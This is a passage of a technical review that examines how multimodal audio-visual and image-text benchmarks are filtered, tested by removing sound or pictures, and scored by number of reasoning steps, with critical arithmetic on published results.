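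Other automated methods use weaker filters. *Agentic Active Omni-Modal Perception for Multi-Hop Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOV-Bench, which has 519 multiple-choice questions about videos. A language model wrote the questions from transcripts and descriptions of events, with instructions to return nothing if a video had too little evidence for a good question. Language models then tried to answer the questions without the video, and the researchers removed those the models got right. People checked the rest for correct answers, natural wording and agreement with the video. Xu and colleagues intended every question to need both sound and picture, but neither filtering stage tests the questions with sound alone or picture alone. A question that can be answered from the transcript alone could therefore remain if the human checkers missed it.

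Automated writing also produces many questions that have to be discarded. For *MultiHaystack* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote about 30 candidate questions for each image, document or video. Models removed questions with several valid answers, and people removed those that lacked a specific anchor, such as an object, a place or a time. A further test removed questions that a model could answer without finding the source. Only 747 questions remained, apparently based on 282 different sources. At 30 candidates each, those sources alone would have produced about 8,500 questions, so at most about 9% survived. Removing questions that a model can answer without the source shows that the remaining ones need the source, but not that they need its pictures, because some sources are documents and the necessary fact may be ordinary printed text.

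### Dropping questions that ChatGPT can answer

MERRIN's reviewers also used a model as a filter, but to catch questions that were too easy to be informative. They tried each question on ChatGPT's website with browsing switched on, and revised or removed any that it consistently answered correctly. This may also expose shortcuts that the two-pass search missed, since ChatGPT receives the whole question and may look for the answer in a different way. The search tool for GPT models that Wang and colleagues tested can't process video or sound. If the website had the same limit, consistently correct answers to a question about a video would suggest that the answer is available outside the video.

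The drawback is that "difficult" then means difficult for ChatGPT at the time of the test. Wang and colleagues don't specify which version they used or how many correct answers counted as consistent. OpenAI also changes the model behind the website, so other researchers can't repeat the filtering exactly. The reviewers would have kept different questions if they had used another company's model or run the same test six months later. The filtering also affects how to compare models' scores, because the reviewers chose questions partly by how one company's model answered them.

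Filtering for difficulty can also increase the share of questions with mistakes. If the reference answer is wrong, ChatGPT will rarely match it, and the question will look hard. Suppose 10 of 200 draft questions have wrong reference answers, and ChatGPT consistently answers 76 of the other 190 (40%) correctly. Removing those 76 leaves 124 questions and raises the share with wrong reference answers from 5% to about 8%. It is therefore important for a second person to derive each answer again from the sources, as MERRIN's reviewers did.

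## Checking the requirement by taking a modality away

After writing a benchmark, researchers can check whether its questions need a modality by running them again without it, a test called a modality ablation. OmniQA uses this test to filter individual questions, but most researchers use it to compare a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark with and without the modality.

The test has four common versions:

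- Question only: the model gets the question and any answer options. Correct answers come from memory, from clues in the wording or from luck. When Wang and colleagues ran MERRIN without a search tool, they were doing a test of this kind.
- Text only: the model also gets any text that belongs to the item, such as an article. If the item has no such text, this is the same as the question-only test.
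- Audio only: the model gets the question and the soundtrack but no frames.
- Video only: the model gets the question and the frames but no sound.

For the video-only version, researchers can withhold the sound from a model that accepts it or use a second model that doesn't accept sound. Withholding it from the same model is the cleaner comparison.

### Earlier tests with images

Researchers began by removing images. Goyal, Khot and colleagues pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017) that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". A model could learn these frequencies, called answer priors, and do fairly well without using the image. For VQA v2, they collected pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. A model that ignores the images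 gives the same answer both times, so it gets at most one right.

Large language models introduced a different shortcut, because they have already learned many of the facts needed to answer the questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reported that Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, without receiving any images. The paper also introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that people had checked for dependence on the image. For *MMMU-Pro* (2024), Yue, Zheng and colleagues removed MMMU questions that text-only models could answer, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a version with the question printed inside the picture. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 percentage points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU.

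A run without the image finds only the shortcuts that the chosen model already uses. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more thorough search in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*. They divide the test questions into several parts, train a language model on the text and answers of all parts but one, and test it on the part they left out. They repeat this for each part. The model never receives an image, so a high score means the text predicts the answers. For example, if most rooms in a set of videos had about the same floor area, the model could learn to give that figure every time.

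Brown and colleagues found such patterns in all four benchmarks they examined, including MMMU and Video-MME. Their method also estimates how predictable each question is, so designers can remove the most predictable ones. A high score means a shortcut exists, though ordinary models, which haven't trained on the test questions, may not have used it.

### Four benchmarks without their sound

Lin and colleagues applied the removal test to their own benchmark and to four earlier benchmarks of questions about videos with sound. They gave the videos without sound to Qwen3.5-Plus, which does not take audio, and the videos with sound to a related model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

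| Questions | Silent video | Video with sound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSense | 57.9 | 62.8 | 4.9 |
| Daily-Omni | 68.8 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| OmniVideoBench | 44.9 | 53.8 | 8.9 |
| JointAVBench | 60.4 | 74.1 | 13.7 |
| OmniReasoningBench, over video, multiple choice | 17.2 | 42.7 | 25.5 |
| OmniReasoningBench, over video, open-ended | 8.7 | 41.9 | 33.2 |
| OmniReasoningBench, beyond video, multiple choice | 46.0 | 60.4 | 14.4 |
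| OmniReasoningBench, beyond video, open-ended | 30.0 | 40.7 | 10.7 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that 44.9% to 68.8% of the questions in the earlier benchmarks can be answered without audio. These figures are somewhat too high because they include lucky guesses. OmniVideoBench questions have four options, so a model that knows the answers to a share k of them and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 44.9% then corresponds to a k of about 27%. This correction is rough because a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

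Similar arithmetic gives an upper limit on how many questions need the sound. A model given silent video can only guess on those questions, so it will get about three in four of them wrong. Without sound, Qwen3.5-Plus got 55.1% of OmniVideoBench wrong, so at most about 73% of the questions (55.1 divided by 75) can need the sound, allowing for luck in the guesses. This gives no lower limit, because the model may also have failed questions it could have answered from the picture.

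Using two different models matters little, at least on OmniReasoningBench. Lin and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus the silent videos from that benchmark, and it scored 14.9% on the multiple-choice questions and 6.9% on the open-ended ones. Both scores are about two points below Qwen3.5-Plus's, so sound accounts for the whole gap in the table. If Qwen3.5-Plus is also slightly better with silent videos from the other four benchmarks, the table slightly understates how much sound helps there.

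The last two rows are less favourable to OmniReasoningBench. They cover the 400 questions that ask a model to apply something from a video to a new situation. In one question, the video explains how an angling competition is scored, and the model has to work out the total for another team from a new figure that lists the team's catch. Sound added 14.4 and 10.7 points on these 400 questions, which is within the range that Lin and colleagues found for the earlier benchmarks. A model may be able to answer some of these questions from the new figure, the silent video and general knowledge. The claim that both sound and picture are indispensable has much better support for the 750 questions about events within a video.

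Even for those 750, the low scores are partly due to OmniQA's filter, which kept only questions that its model got wrong when given one modality. A similar model would repeat many of those mistakes. But models from two companies show the gap. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 53.3% on the multiple-choice questions to 19.7% without the sound and 20.5% without the picture. Gemini and Qwen models may make some of the same mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a fall of more than 30 points.

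### The single-modality oracle

Accuracy can fall in both single-modality runs even if no question needs both modalities. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark depend only on the sound and the other half only on the picture. A perfect model would get half of them right with either modality alone and all of them with both.

Lin and colleagues tested for this with a single-modality oracle, which counts a question as solved if the model got it right in either the audio-only or the video-only run. In the example, the oracle would also reach 100%, so having both modalities at once would add nothing. On the 750 questions about events within a video, three models did better with both than the oracle did:

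| Model and format | Sound only | Picture only | Oracle | Both | Both minus oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, multiple choice | 22.7 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, open-ended | 9.9 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 41.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiple choice | 26.1 | 22.4 | 41.9 | 51.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, open-ended | 14.7 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 46.9 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, multiple choice | 20.5 | 19.7 | 37.1 | 53.3 | 16.3 |
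| Gemini 3.5 Flash, open-ended | 12.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 46.9 | 26.7 |

For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, Lin and colleagues also report how many questions changed from right to wrong or the other way round. The model solved 212 questions only when it had both modalities, and it missed 77 with both that it had solved with one. The difference is 135 questions, or 18% of 750, which is the average of the 10.4 and 25.6 points in the table. The other two counts follow from its accuracy:

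| | Right with both | Wrong with both |
|---|---|---|
| Right with sound alone or picture alone | 105 | 77 |
| Wrong with each alone | 212 | 356 |

Luck cannot explain this pattern, because it would favor the oracle, which gets two attempts at each question while the model with both modalities gets one. Suppose a model were guessing, with the same chance p of being right in every run. It would be right only in the run with both modalities with probability p(1 − p)², and wrong in that run but right in at least one of the others with probability p(1 − p)(2 − p). The ratio of the first probability to the second is (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is always less than a half, so guessing would produce fewer than half as many questions of the first kind as of the second. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had nearly three times as many.

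The oracle's second attempt also helps explain why having both modalities helps less on multiple-choice questions. With four options, two independent guesses include the right answer 44% of the time.

The overlap between the single-modality runs is another check. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus solved 37 of the 375 open-ended questions from the sound alone and 26 from the picture alone. It solved 61 in at least one of the two runs, so it solved only two in both. If a question's wording gave the answer away, the model should usually have been right in both runs, so very few of these questions can have that fault. For the 375 multiple-choice questions, the overlap was 20.

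But the 212 questions are not necessarily the ones that need both modalities. If a speaker mumbles a price that also appears on a blurred sign, a model might need both sources to work out the price, even though a person could get it from either one. The model probably also got some of the 212 right by guessing. Some of the 77 questions in the opposite group may have been lucky guesses in a single-modality run, and in others the additional input may have misled the model. The test provides hardly any information about the 356 questions the model never answered correctly, almost half of the total.

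### From a lower score to a necessary modality

A researcher who finds that accuracy falls without the sound may conclude that every question needs the sound. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The average change is representative of individual questions.
- Models choose correct answers because of the evidence, and not by guessing or from clues in the options.
- The model is able to use the evidence when it has it.
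- Removing the sound changes only what the model can know, and not how it approaches the task.

Three benchmarks from 2026 help test these assumptions. *MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) has 20,000 questions about 11,877 web videos, and each question is meant to need both sound and picture. *SAVU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has questions about where sounds come from and how their positions relate to what is on screen. *OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as assistants that watch a video and help a user with a task, such as following a recipe.

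| | MMOU | SAVU-Bench | OmniAssistBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20,000 | 1,066, of which 81 in the removal test | 685 |
| Answer format in the removal test | Ten options; also open-ended | Two or four options | Open-ended |
| Models in the removal test | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Without the sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 57.5% to 39.9% | Average fall of 3.5 points | Little change on some tasks, and a gain on one |
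| Without the picture | Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 57.5% to 35.1% | Average fall of 4.3 points | Clear falls on most tasks |

#### Averages can hide changes

Qwen3-Omni scored 36.3% on MMOU's multiple-choice questions both with the picture alone and with picture and sound. The sound may have changed no answers, or it may have corrected as many as it spoiled. Only a question-by-question count, like the one for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, could show which happened.

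The open-ended results suggest the sound did matter. Goel and colleagues removed the options and had GPT-5 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, faithfulness and clarity, with correctness counting for half. Adding the sound to the picture raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 1.62 to 2.81 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 2.20 to 3.74. Without the sound, neither model scored much above the 1.7 or so that a clearly written answer would get if it failed on the other three criteria.

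The size of the effect also depends on details of the test. In their main results, Goel and colleagues report that Qwen3-Omni scored 46.0% with both modalities, compared with 36.3% in the removal test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.2%, compared with 57.5%. If 46.0% is the right figure for Qwen3-Omni, the sound added almost ten points instead of none. The main results use the prompt that worked best for each model, which may explain some of the difference.

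#### Options can give the answer away

MMOU's questions have ten options each, so random guessing would score 10%. Qwen3-235B, a text-only model, got 37.5% from the question and options alone. That is almost four times the random score and only 6.5 points below the 44.0% that Qwen3-VL-32B got with the silent videos. Goel and colleagues take their text-only results as confirmation that the benchmark has minimal textual bias, which seems too generous given these scores.

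One easily identified clue is the option "None of the above". To make the test harder, Goel and colleagues substituted it for one of the options in about 4,000 of the 15,000 questions in the main test set. In 2,000 of these it replaced the correct answer, so it is right half the time it appears. A model that chose it whenever it appeared and otherwise guessed at random would get about 21% of the questions right, roughly twice the random score, without understanding any of them. The substitutions probably also explain why the last option, J, is correct for 19.6% of the questions. Goel and colleagues shuffled the options during testing, so a model can't benefit from the position, but it can still benefit from the phrase.

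The way the options were produced may also give clues. People wrote the correct answers and GPT-5.2 polished them slightly, then GPT-5.2 wrote the nine wrong options for each question. Four of the wrong options use real details from the video and five are invented. A model can raise its chance of guessing correctly from one in ten to one in five by choosing only among the five options that seem to describe the same video.

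These results don't necessarily contradict the manual check by Goel and colleagues, who examined a fifth of the questions and found that all of those depended strictly on both sound and picture. One question asks how many shadows are visible at a skate park when a horn starts to blare. Without options, a person needs the horn to find the moment and the picture to count the shadows, but a list of options can make the question guessable. Options helped models even when they had the full video. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right option for 21.1% of the questions on which its open-ended answers scored below 2 out of 5 for correctness.

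#### A weak model has little to lose

The removal test in SAVU-Bench covers only the 81 questions that require spatial reasoning. In one example, a silent red box and a guitarist are in view, and a man is talking outside the frame. The model has to work out where the man is relative to the box. The picture shows where the box is relative to the guitarist, and the sound indicates where the man is relative to the guitar.

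All 12 models did better with both modalities than with either one, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that sound and picture complement each other. But each question counts for 1.2 percentage points, so the average drops of 3.5 and 4.3 points are only about three or four questions. Six of the models got just one fewer question right when one of the modalities was removed.

The models also scored close to chance even with both modalities, between 42.0% and 51.9%. Of the 81 questions, 66 have two options and 15 have four, so random guessing would average about 45%. Guessing alone would make scores vary by about five points in either direction. All 12 models' scores moved in the same direction when a modality was removed, which would be very unlikely if the models were guessing independently. But they answered the same questions and may share biases, such as preferring one option when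 an input is missing.

One reason for the low scores is that 11 of the 12 models received the sound in mono. A model can recognise a guitar or a man's voice in mono, but mono doesn't contain the differences between channels that indicate direction. Chen and colleagues had therefore removed the most important evidence for these models before the test began. Only Spatial-Omni received four-channel sound, and it lost 6.2 points, or five questions, without it. People who heard a version of the recordings with directional sound answered 85% of a sample of 30 questions correctly, so the questions can be answered from the recordings.

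For models like these, adding evidence may be more informative than removing it. Removing the original sound lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by only 3.7 points, but when Chen and colleagues told the model the relevant positions and which sounds matched which objects, its score rose from 49.4% to 77.8%.

On some OmniAssistBench tasks, models did almost as well without the sound. Sun and colleagues similarly think that the models were already struggling, so removing the sound mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. The scoring makes this hard to detect, because a response that follows the instruction but is factually wrong can still get 40 points out of 100. MiniCPM-o-4.5 averaged only 46.0 with both modalities, so the scores of many of its answers could not fall much further.

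#### Removing an input can change the task

Sun and colleagues put most of OmniAssistBench's questions into the soundtrack, as if a user were asking an assistant aloud. When they removed the sound, they had to supply these questions as text, so the models lost the sounds in the video but gained a written version of the question. If a model follows written instructions more reliably than spoken ones, this test would understate the harm from losing the sound.

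The change may have mattered especially for tasks in which the assistant has to wait. A user might ask for the licence plate of the next taxi, and the assistant should say nothing until a taxi arrives. All four models did better on these tasks without the sound. Sun and colleagues explain that, with the sound on, the models treated background conversations as new requests and lost track of the original one. This is plausible, but the written request was also easier to tell apart from everything else. To separate the two effects, one could give the models the written request in both conditions and remove only the background sound.

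Removing an input can also lower accuracy for reasons other than the loss of evidence. A model trained mostly on videos with sound may do worse on silent ones because they are unfamiliar. If a question asks what a speaker said, a model without the sound may refuse to answer, even though a guess would sometimes be correct. The scores alone don't show how much of the drop comes from these effects and how much from missing evidence.

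Researchers can reduce this problem by removing the relevant information while keeping the input in its usual form. The mono recordings in SAVU-Bench do this by accident, since they preserve the words and instruments but lose the direction of the sound. To do it deliberately, researchers could compare four-channel recordings with mono versions copied onto four channels, so that the model receives the same kind of file each time. For speech, they could replace only the sentence that contains the necessary fact.

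Sometimes removing a modality changes only the style of the answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without the video on tasks where the assistant has to give advice suited to the user's surroundings. With the video, it tended to list timestamps and descriptions of what it had noticed, while with only the audio it answered more conversationally. The scoring system penalises answers that don't sound like natural speech.

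## The steps of a question and where non-text evidence enters

Removing the sound or the pictures can show that a benchmark depends on them, but not at which step of a question a model needs them. A video may contain the final answer, or only a fact that the model needs to continue its search. This difference affects what happens when the model misreads the video, and how easily the model can answer correctly without watching it.

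### Evidence as the answer and as an intermediate step

Non-text evidence serves as the answer when the model has to take the final answer from it. It serves as an intermediate step when it supplies only a fact needed on the way to the answer. The invented lighthouse on Marrick Island can illustrate each role, and a question that has both:

- **As the answer:** What number was on the boat that took the last lighthouse keeper off Marrick Island? A newspaper names the keeper, and the video of his departure shows the number 58 on the bow.
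- **As an intermediate step:** Who built that boat? The model reads the number in the video and looks it up in a register of fishing boats, which names the builder in text.
- **Both:** What colour is that boat's hull today? The model reads the number in the video, learns from the register that a museum bought the boat and renamed it, and finds a recent photograph on the museum's website. The video supplies an intermediate fact, and the photograph supplies the answer.

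If the model misreads 58 as 53 in the first question, it gives a wrong answer and no later step can correct it. In the second question, the same mistake leads to the wrong entry in the register, though the model may then find that boat 53 sank years before the keeper left. But it can also skip the video if the boatyard's website mentions the keeper.

According to Wang and colleagues, the two roles are about equally common in MERRIN, and some questions have both. Hou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *InterLV-Search*, call visual evidence an endpoint if it holds the answer and a pivot if it determines what to search for next. They classify BrowseComp-V³ and VisBrowse-Bench as benchmarks where the images a model finds serve only as endpoints. The two harder levels of their own 2,061-question benchmark also use images as pivots.

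Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossModalQA*, divide 1,863 questions about Wikipedia articles and images into five kinds of path:

- Vision to text: the question describes what something looks like, such as a cathedral with two square towers and a rose window, and asks for a fact about it, such as its country.
- Text to vision: facts identify something, such as a portrait in a certain museum, and the question asks about its appearance.
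- Vision to text to vision: the model identifies one thing by its appearance, follows facts to another, and reports what that one looks like.
- Multi-image intersection: the model identifies several things by their appearance and finds what they have in common.
- Image set: the model checks pictures of a whole group, for example to find out which species of *Brassica* have yellow flowers.

All the questions contain only text, so questions of the first kind give a description instead of a photograph. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the correct articles, the correct images, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained every fact in the reference answer and nothing unsupported.

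| Kind of path | Neither | Articles | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision to text | 20.2 | 75.7 | 30.9 | 77.3 |
| Text to vision | 29.8 | 31.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
| Vision to text to vision | 37.2 | 39.4 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Multi-image intersection | 21.7 | 81.1 | 43.5 | 82.9 |
| Image set | 8.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

In vision-to-text questions, where the image is an intermediate step, adding the images to the articles raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. GPT-4o already had the right article, which names the cathedral and its country, whereas an agent searching on its own might need the picture to identify the cathedral. In text-to-vision questions, the images alone worked slightly better than images and articles together. Cai and colleagues explain that supplying the target image reveals what the model was supposed to identify from the articles.

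When researchers supply the evidence, a model can skip the earlier steps because it already has the source that contains the answer. Removing the images in such a test will therefore tend to understate how much a searching agent needs them for the intermediate steps.

### Counting steps

People can count the steps in the same question differently. The OmniReasoningBench question about the mother and the ring requires three pieces of evidence (her age, the current date and the engraved year) and two calculations. Counting the pieces of evidence gives three steps, while counting every fact the model has to find or work out gives five. Counting only the links in the longest chain of dependent facts, from the age to the year of birth to the answer, gives two.

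Benchmarks also differ in how they count steps. Wang, Rangapur and colleagues, in *Piecing It All Together*, count each piece of evidence as a step. Their dataset, MMCV, has 15,569 claims that a model has to judge as supported or refuted. A claim with three pieces of evidence is a three-step claim, whether or not one piece leads to the next.

Cai and colleagues count links. They draw the evidence for each question as a network in which every image and every entity (a person, place or thing) is a point, and lines connect related points. The number of steps h in a question q is the distance from the answer a to the farthest point v in that question's network:

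h(q) = max d(v, a)

Here d is the number of links on the shortest route between two points. The cathedral question has two steps, one from the image to the cathedral and one from the cathedral to the country. In the *Brassica* question, the longest such route runs from the picture of one species to that species, then to the genus, then to another species in the answer. This counts as three steps whether the genus has three species or thirty, although thirty pictures take much more work. Under MMCV's rule, each picture would add a step.

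Annotators can also disagree about whether recognising something is a step. Cai and colleagues always count the link between an image and what it shows, but a person who knows the Eiffel Tower at sight would hardly notice making that link. One annotator may have to look up a fact that another already knows. Search results can change the count too, because a single page may answer two sub-questions that the writer expected a model to look up separately.

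These differences make it risky to compare step counts across benchmarks. The average is 2.6 in MOV-Bench and 3.5 in CrossModalQA, while the two harder levels of InterLV-Search have estimated averages of 6.0 and 6.9. A question from InterLV-Search probably takes more steps than one from MOV-Bench, but not necessarily by the ratio of their averages.

A single number also leaves out how the steps fit together. *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) distinguishes chains, in which each fact depends on the one before, from fan-out questions, in which a model can collect several facts in any order and then combine them. The hardest level of InterLV-Search has both simple chains and branching questions, where the agent must compare entities and then continue from one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 52.0% of the simple chains and 37.9% of the branching questions, while GPT-5.4 answered 51.1% and 33.8%.

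### Multiplying the chances of success

A simple estimate of accuracy on multi-step questions assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If a model completes each step with probability p, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.8, it would get 64% of two-step questions right, 51% of three-step questions and 41% of four-step questions. The tasks in VisSearch-Bench average 17.6 steps, and at that length it would succeed about 2% of the time. To solve half of them, it would need a p of about 0.96.

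Multiplying is always correct for the chance of completing every step, as long as each factor is the chance of completing a step after the earlier ones have gone right:

P(all three steps) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

Problems arise when researchers measure each step separately and multiply the results, or when they assume that a right answer requires every step.

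Success on one step is often correlated with success on the next. Suppose half the questions are about well-documented subjects, where a model completes 95% of steps, and half are about obscure ones, where it completes 65%. The average is still 80%, but the model completes all three steps in about 57% of questions, instead of the 51% we would expect if the steps were independent. However, an agent that uses most of its permitted searches on the first step has fewer left for the others, which makes success on all three less likely. If we know only that a model completes each of three steps 80% of the time, its chance of completing them all could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

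The model may also guess the last step. If it guesses at random among four options whenever it fails, its score on three-step questions rises from 51% to 63%. Guessing also makes the number of steps appear less important, because the fall in accuracy from two steps to four shrinks from 23 percentage points to 17. Open-ended questions can also be guessed when they have few plausible answers. Without any articles or images, GPT-4o answered 37.2% of the vision-to-text-to-vision questions in CrossModalQA but only 20.2% of the vision-to-text ones. The vision-to-text-to-vision questions have an extra visual step, but they end in an answer such as a colour or a shape, which is easier to guess than most names.

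### Chains that models can bypass

A model may also reach the answer without taking every step. Researchers first studied this problem in text-only benchmarks. Questions in HotpotQA (2018) are meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that considered each paragraph separately and so could not combine them. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, which was comparable to the best multi-step models of the time. People without all the necessary paragraphs could still answer more than 80% of the questions.

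One reason is that a question often reveals the type of answer it needs. If the question is who built the keeper's boat and only one of the available paragraphs names a boatbuilder, a model can give that name without identifying the boat.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) described a broader problem they called disconnected reasoning. A model may use both paragraphs but never connect them, for example by taking a likely answer from one and separately noticing that the other is relevant. To measure this, they split the supporting facts into two groups and checked whether a model could succeed by processing each group alone and combining the results. XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 72 F1 points on HotpotQA, but only 18 of them came from reasoning that connected the facts. The single-modality oracle used by Lin and colleagues is similar, with sound and picture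 in place of the two groups of facts.

In 2022 the same group released MuSiQue, a set of about 25,000 questions with two to four steps. They built each question by combining single-step questions, and kept a combination only if the later question depended on the answer to the earlier one. A model that could handle only single steps scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. This approach would also work with images. For the question about the builder, a writer could ask "Who built this boat?" without giving the boat's number and check whether a model can still answer.

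*RACE* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents on automatically written questions about images, uses a related rule. The selected facts together must leave exactly one possible answer, and removing any one of them must leave more than one. A question about how many years separated two actors' first films meets this condition, because answering it requires both years. On 499 questions that each combine facts about two images, a search agent got 40.9% right with both images and an average of 8.2% with one missing.

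That rule covers only the facts that the question writer selected. A web page might give the difference between the two years directly, so RACE also searches using only the question and rejects the question if the search reveals the answer.

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that agents still reach many answers without the intended evidence. The middle level of InterLV-Search has 225 questions, for which agents search a fixed collection of about 15,000 entities with pictures. For each question, the researchers checked whether the top five results of the agent's final search included the entity whose picture shows the answer.

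| Model | Target found | Accuracy when found | Accuracy when not found | Share of correct answers without the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6% | 73.8% | 23.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 64.8% | 26.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 72.9% | 23.7% | 54.5% |

Finding the target clearly helped, but more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct answers came without finding it. In some of these cases, the agent may have found the picture in an earlier search, which this check would miss. In others, it probably guessed or relied on memory, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 30.9% of the same questions correctly with no search tools. The questions average six steps, so a model that had to complete every step would need to get about 82% of steps right to score 30.9%.

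### Accuracy by number of steps

If steps were the main source of difficulty, accuracy should fall steadily as their number rises. Three benchmarks report scores that allow a direct comparison:

| Benchmark and model | Measure | One step | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOV-Bench, average of eight models | % correct | – | 51.3 | 50.5 | 43.6 |
| MMCV, GPT-4o | F1 | 71.8 | 60.5 | 56.1 | 61.4 |
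| MMCV, Gemini 1.5 Flash | F1 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| MMCV, LLaVA-1.5-7B | F1 | 57.2 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| BRIDGE, ChatGPT | Judge's score, 0 to 5 | 3.69 | 4.43 | 4.42 (three or more) | |
| BRIDGE, Gemini | Judge's score, 0 to 5 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 4.02 (three or more) | |

MOV-Bench provides the best evidence that questions with more steps are harder. Xu and colleagues tested eight omni-modal models on 295 two-step, 138 three-step and 86 four-step questions. Seven of the eight did worse with four steps than with two, but four of them did better with three than with two.

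Overall, accuracy falls much less than the product model predicts. Accuracy of 51.3% on two-step questions implies about 72% per step, and therefore 26% on four-step questions, but the models averaged 43.6%. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the prediction is still only 34% if we assume four options and a random guess after every failure. Correlated steps, educated guesses and steps that the models bypassed could account for the rest.

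Video length affected some models' accuracy more than the number of steps did. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct scored 62.4% on videos shorter than two and a half minutes and 45.5% on videos longer than five minutes, but its accuracy fell by less than four points from two-step to four-step questions. Some of the apparent effect of steps could come from video length, if question writers found more four-step questions in long videos.

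The MMCV results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as claims went from one step to three, but slightly better on four-step claims. LLaVA, a small open model, did better with each added step. Wang, Rangapur and colleagues conclude that more steps make claims harder to verify, but only the GPT-4o and Gemini results from one to three steps support this.

GPT-4o also scored almost the same without any evidence (71.8, 60.7, 56.2 and 61.2), so its trouble with longer claims can't come mainly from combining the evidence. The longer claims may concern facts it was less likely to have learned. They also involve more images, with an average of 0.34 for a one-step claim and 1.29 for a four-step claim, so the number of steps and the mix of modalities change together.

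BRIDGE has 11,857 questions about scientific papers, with evidence in text, tables and figures. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 5. One-step questions got the lowest scores, and questions with three or more steps did about as well as those with two. The low one-step scores may be due to unusual questions rather than the number of steps, because Xiang and colleagues set out to write multi-step questions and tried to filter out single-step shortcuts, leaving few one-step questions. The questions also vary in type and modality. ChatGPT averaged 4.77 on questions about causes but 3.69 on comparisons, and it did worse when the main evidence was a table than when it was text. These differences are far larger than the gap of 0.01 between two steps and three or more.

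In CrossModalQA, GPT-4o did worse on three-step questions than on two-step or four-step questions, even when given all the correct articles and images. Cai and colleagues attribute this to image-set questions, which involve comparing a whole set of pictures and mostly have three steps. GPT-4o got 29.2% of image-set questions right, compared with 64% to 83% for the other kinds.

Of these benchmarks, only MOV-Bench is meant to keep the modalities the same throughout, with every question needing both sound and picture. Comparing CrossModalQA questions with the same kind of path also keeps the modalities fixed, but its overall scores by number of steps mix all five kinds. OmniReasoningBench's questions about events within a video are also meant to need both sound and picture, so we could compare shorter and longer chains among them without changing the modalities. The modalities vary in MMCV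 and BRIDGE.

Even then, the role of the evidence may vary, since a two-step question might end with reading a sign and a four-step question with hearing a name. Researchers could isolate the effect of the number of steps by writing several versions of a question around the same piece of non-text evidence. One version could ask for the number on the boat that took Tom Hale off Marrick Island, and another for the number on the boat that took away the island's last lighthouse keeper. Both depend on the same moment of video, but the second requires an extra step in text to identify the keeper as Hale.

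### Where two-step questions fail

Final scores don't show which step an agent got wrong. To find out, Wang and colleagues prepared 50 two-step questions and had annotators record a sub-question and an answer for each step. They then checked the intermediate answers of their best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the questions it got wrong, the agent failed at the first step in 57.7% and at the second in 42.3%.

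They do not report the number of failures, but if each question counts once, the percentages fit only a total of 26, with 15 at the first step and 11 at the second. If failures were equally likely at either step, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time, so the data provide little evidence of a real difference.

The agent also has more chances to fail at the first step, because it reaches the second only if the first succeeds. It attempted the first step in all 50 questions and failed 15 times (30%), then attempted the second in the remaining 35 and failed 11 times (31%). These figures assume that it completed both steps whenever its final answer was right. The two steps therefore seem about equally difficult. Wang and colleagues correctly report that more failures occur at the first step, but this doesn't mean that finding the first piece of evidence is harder.

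The 11 second-step failures provide even less information about the role of the evidence. Non-text evidence held only the answer in seven of them (63.6%), supplied only an intermediate fact in two (18.2%), and did both in the other two (18.2%). A 95% confidence interval for seven out of 11 runs from about 31% to 89%.

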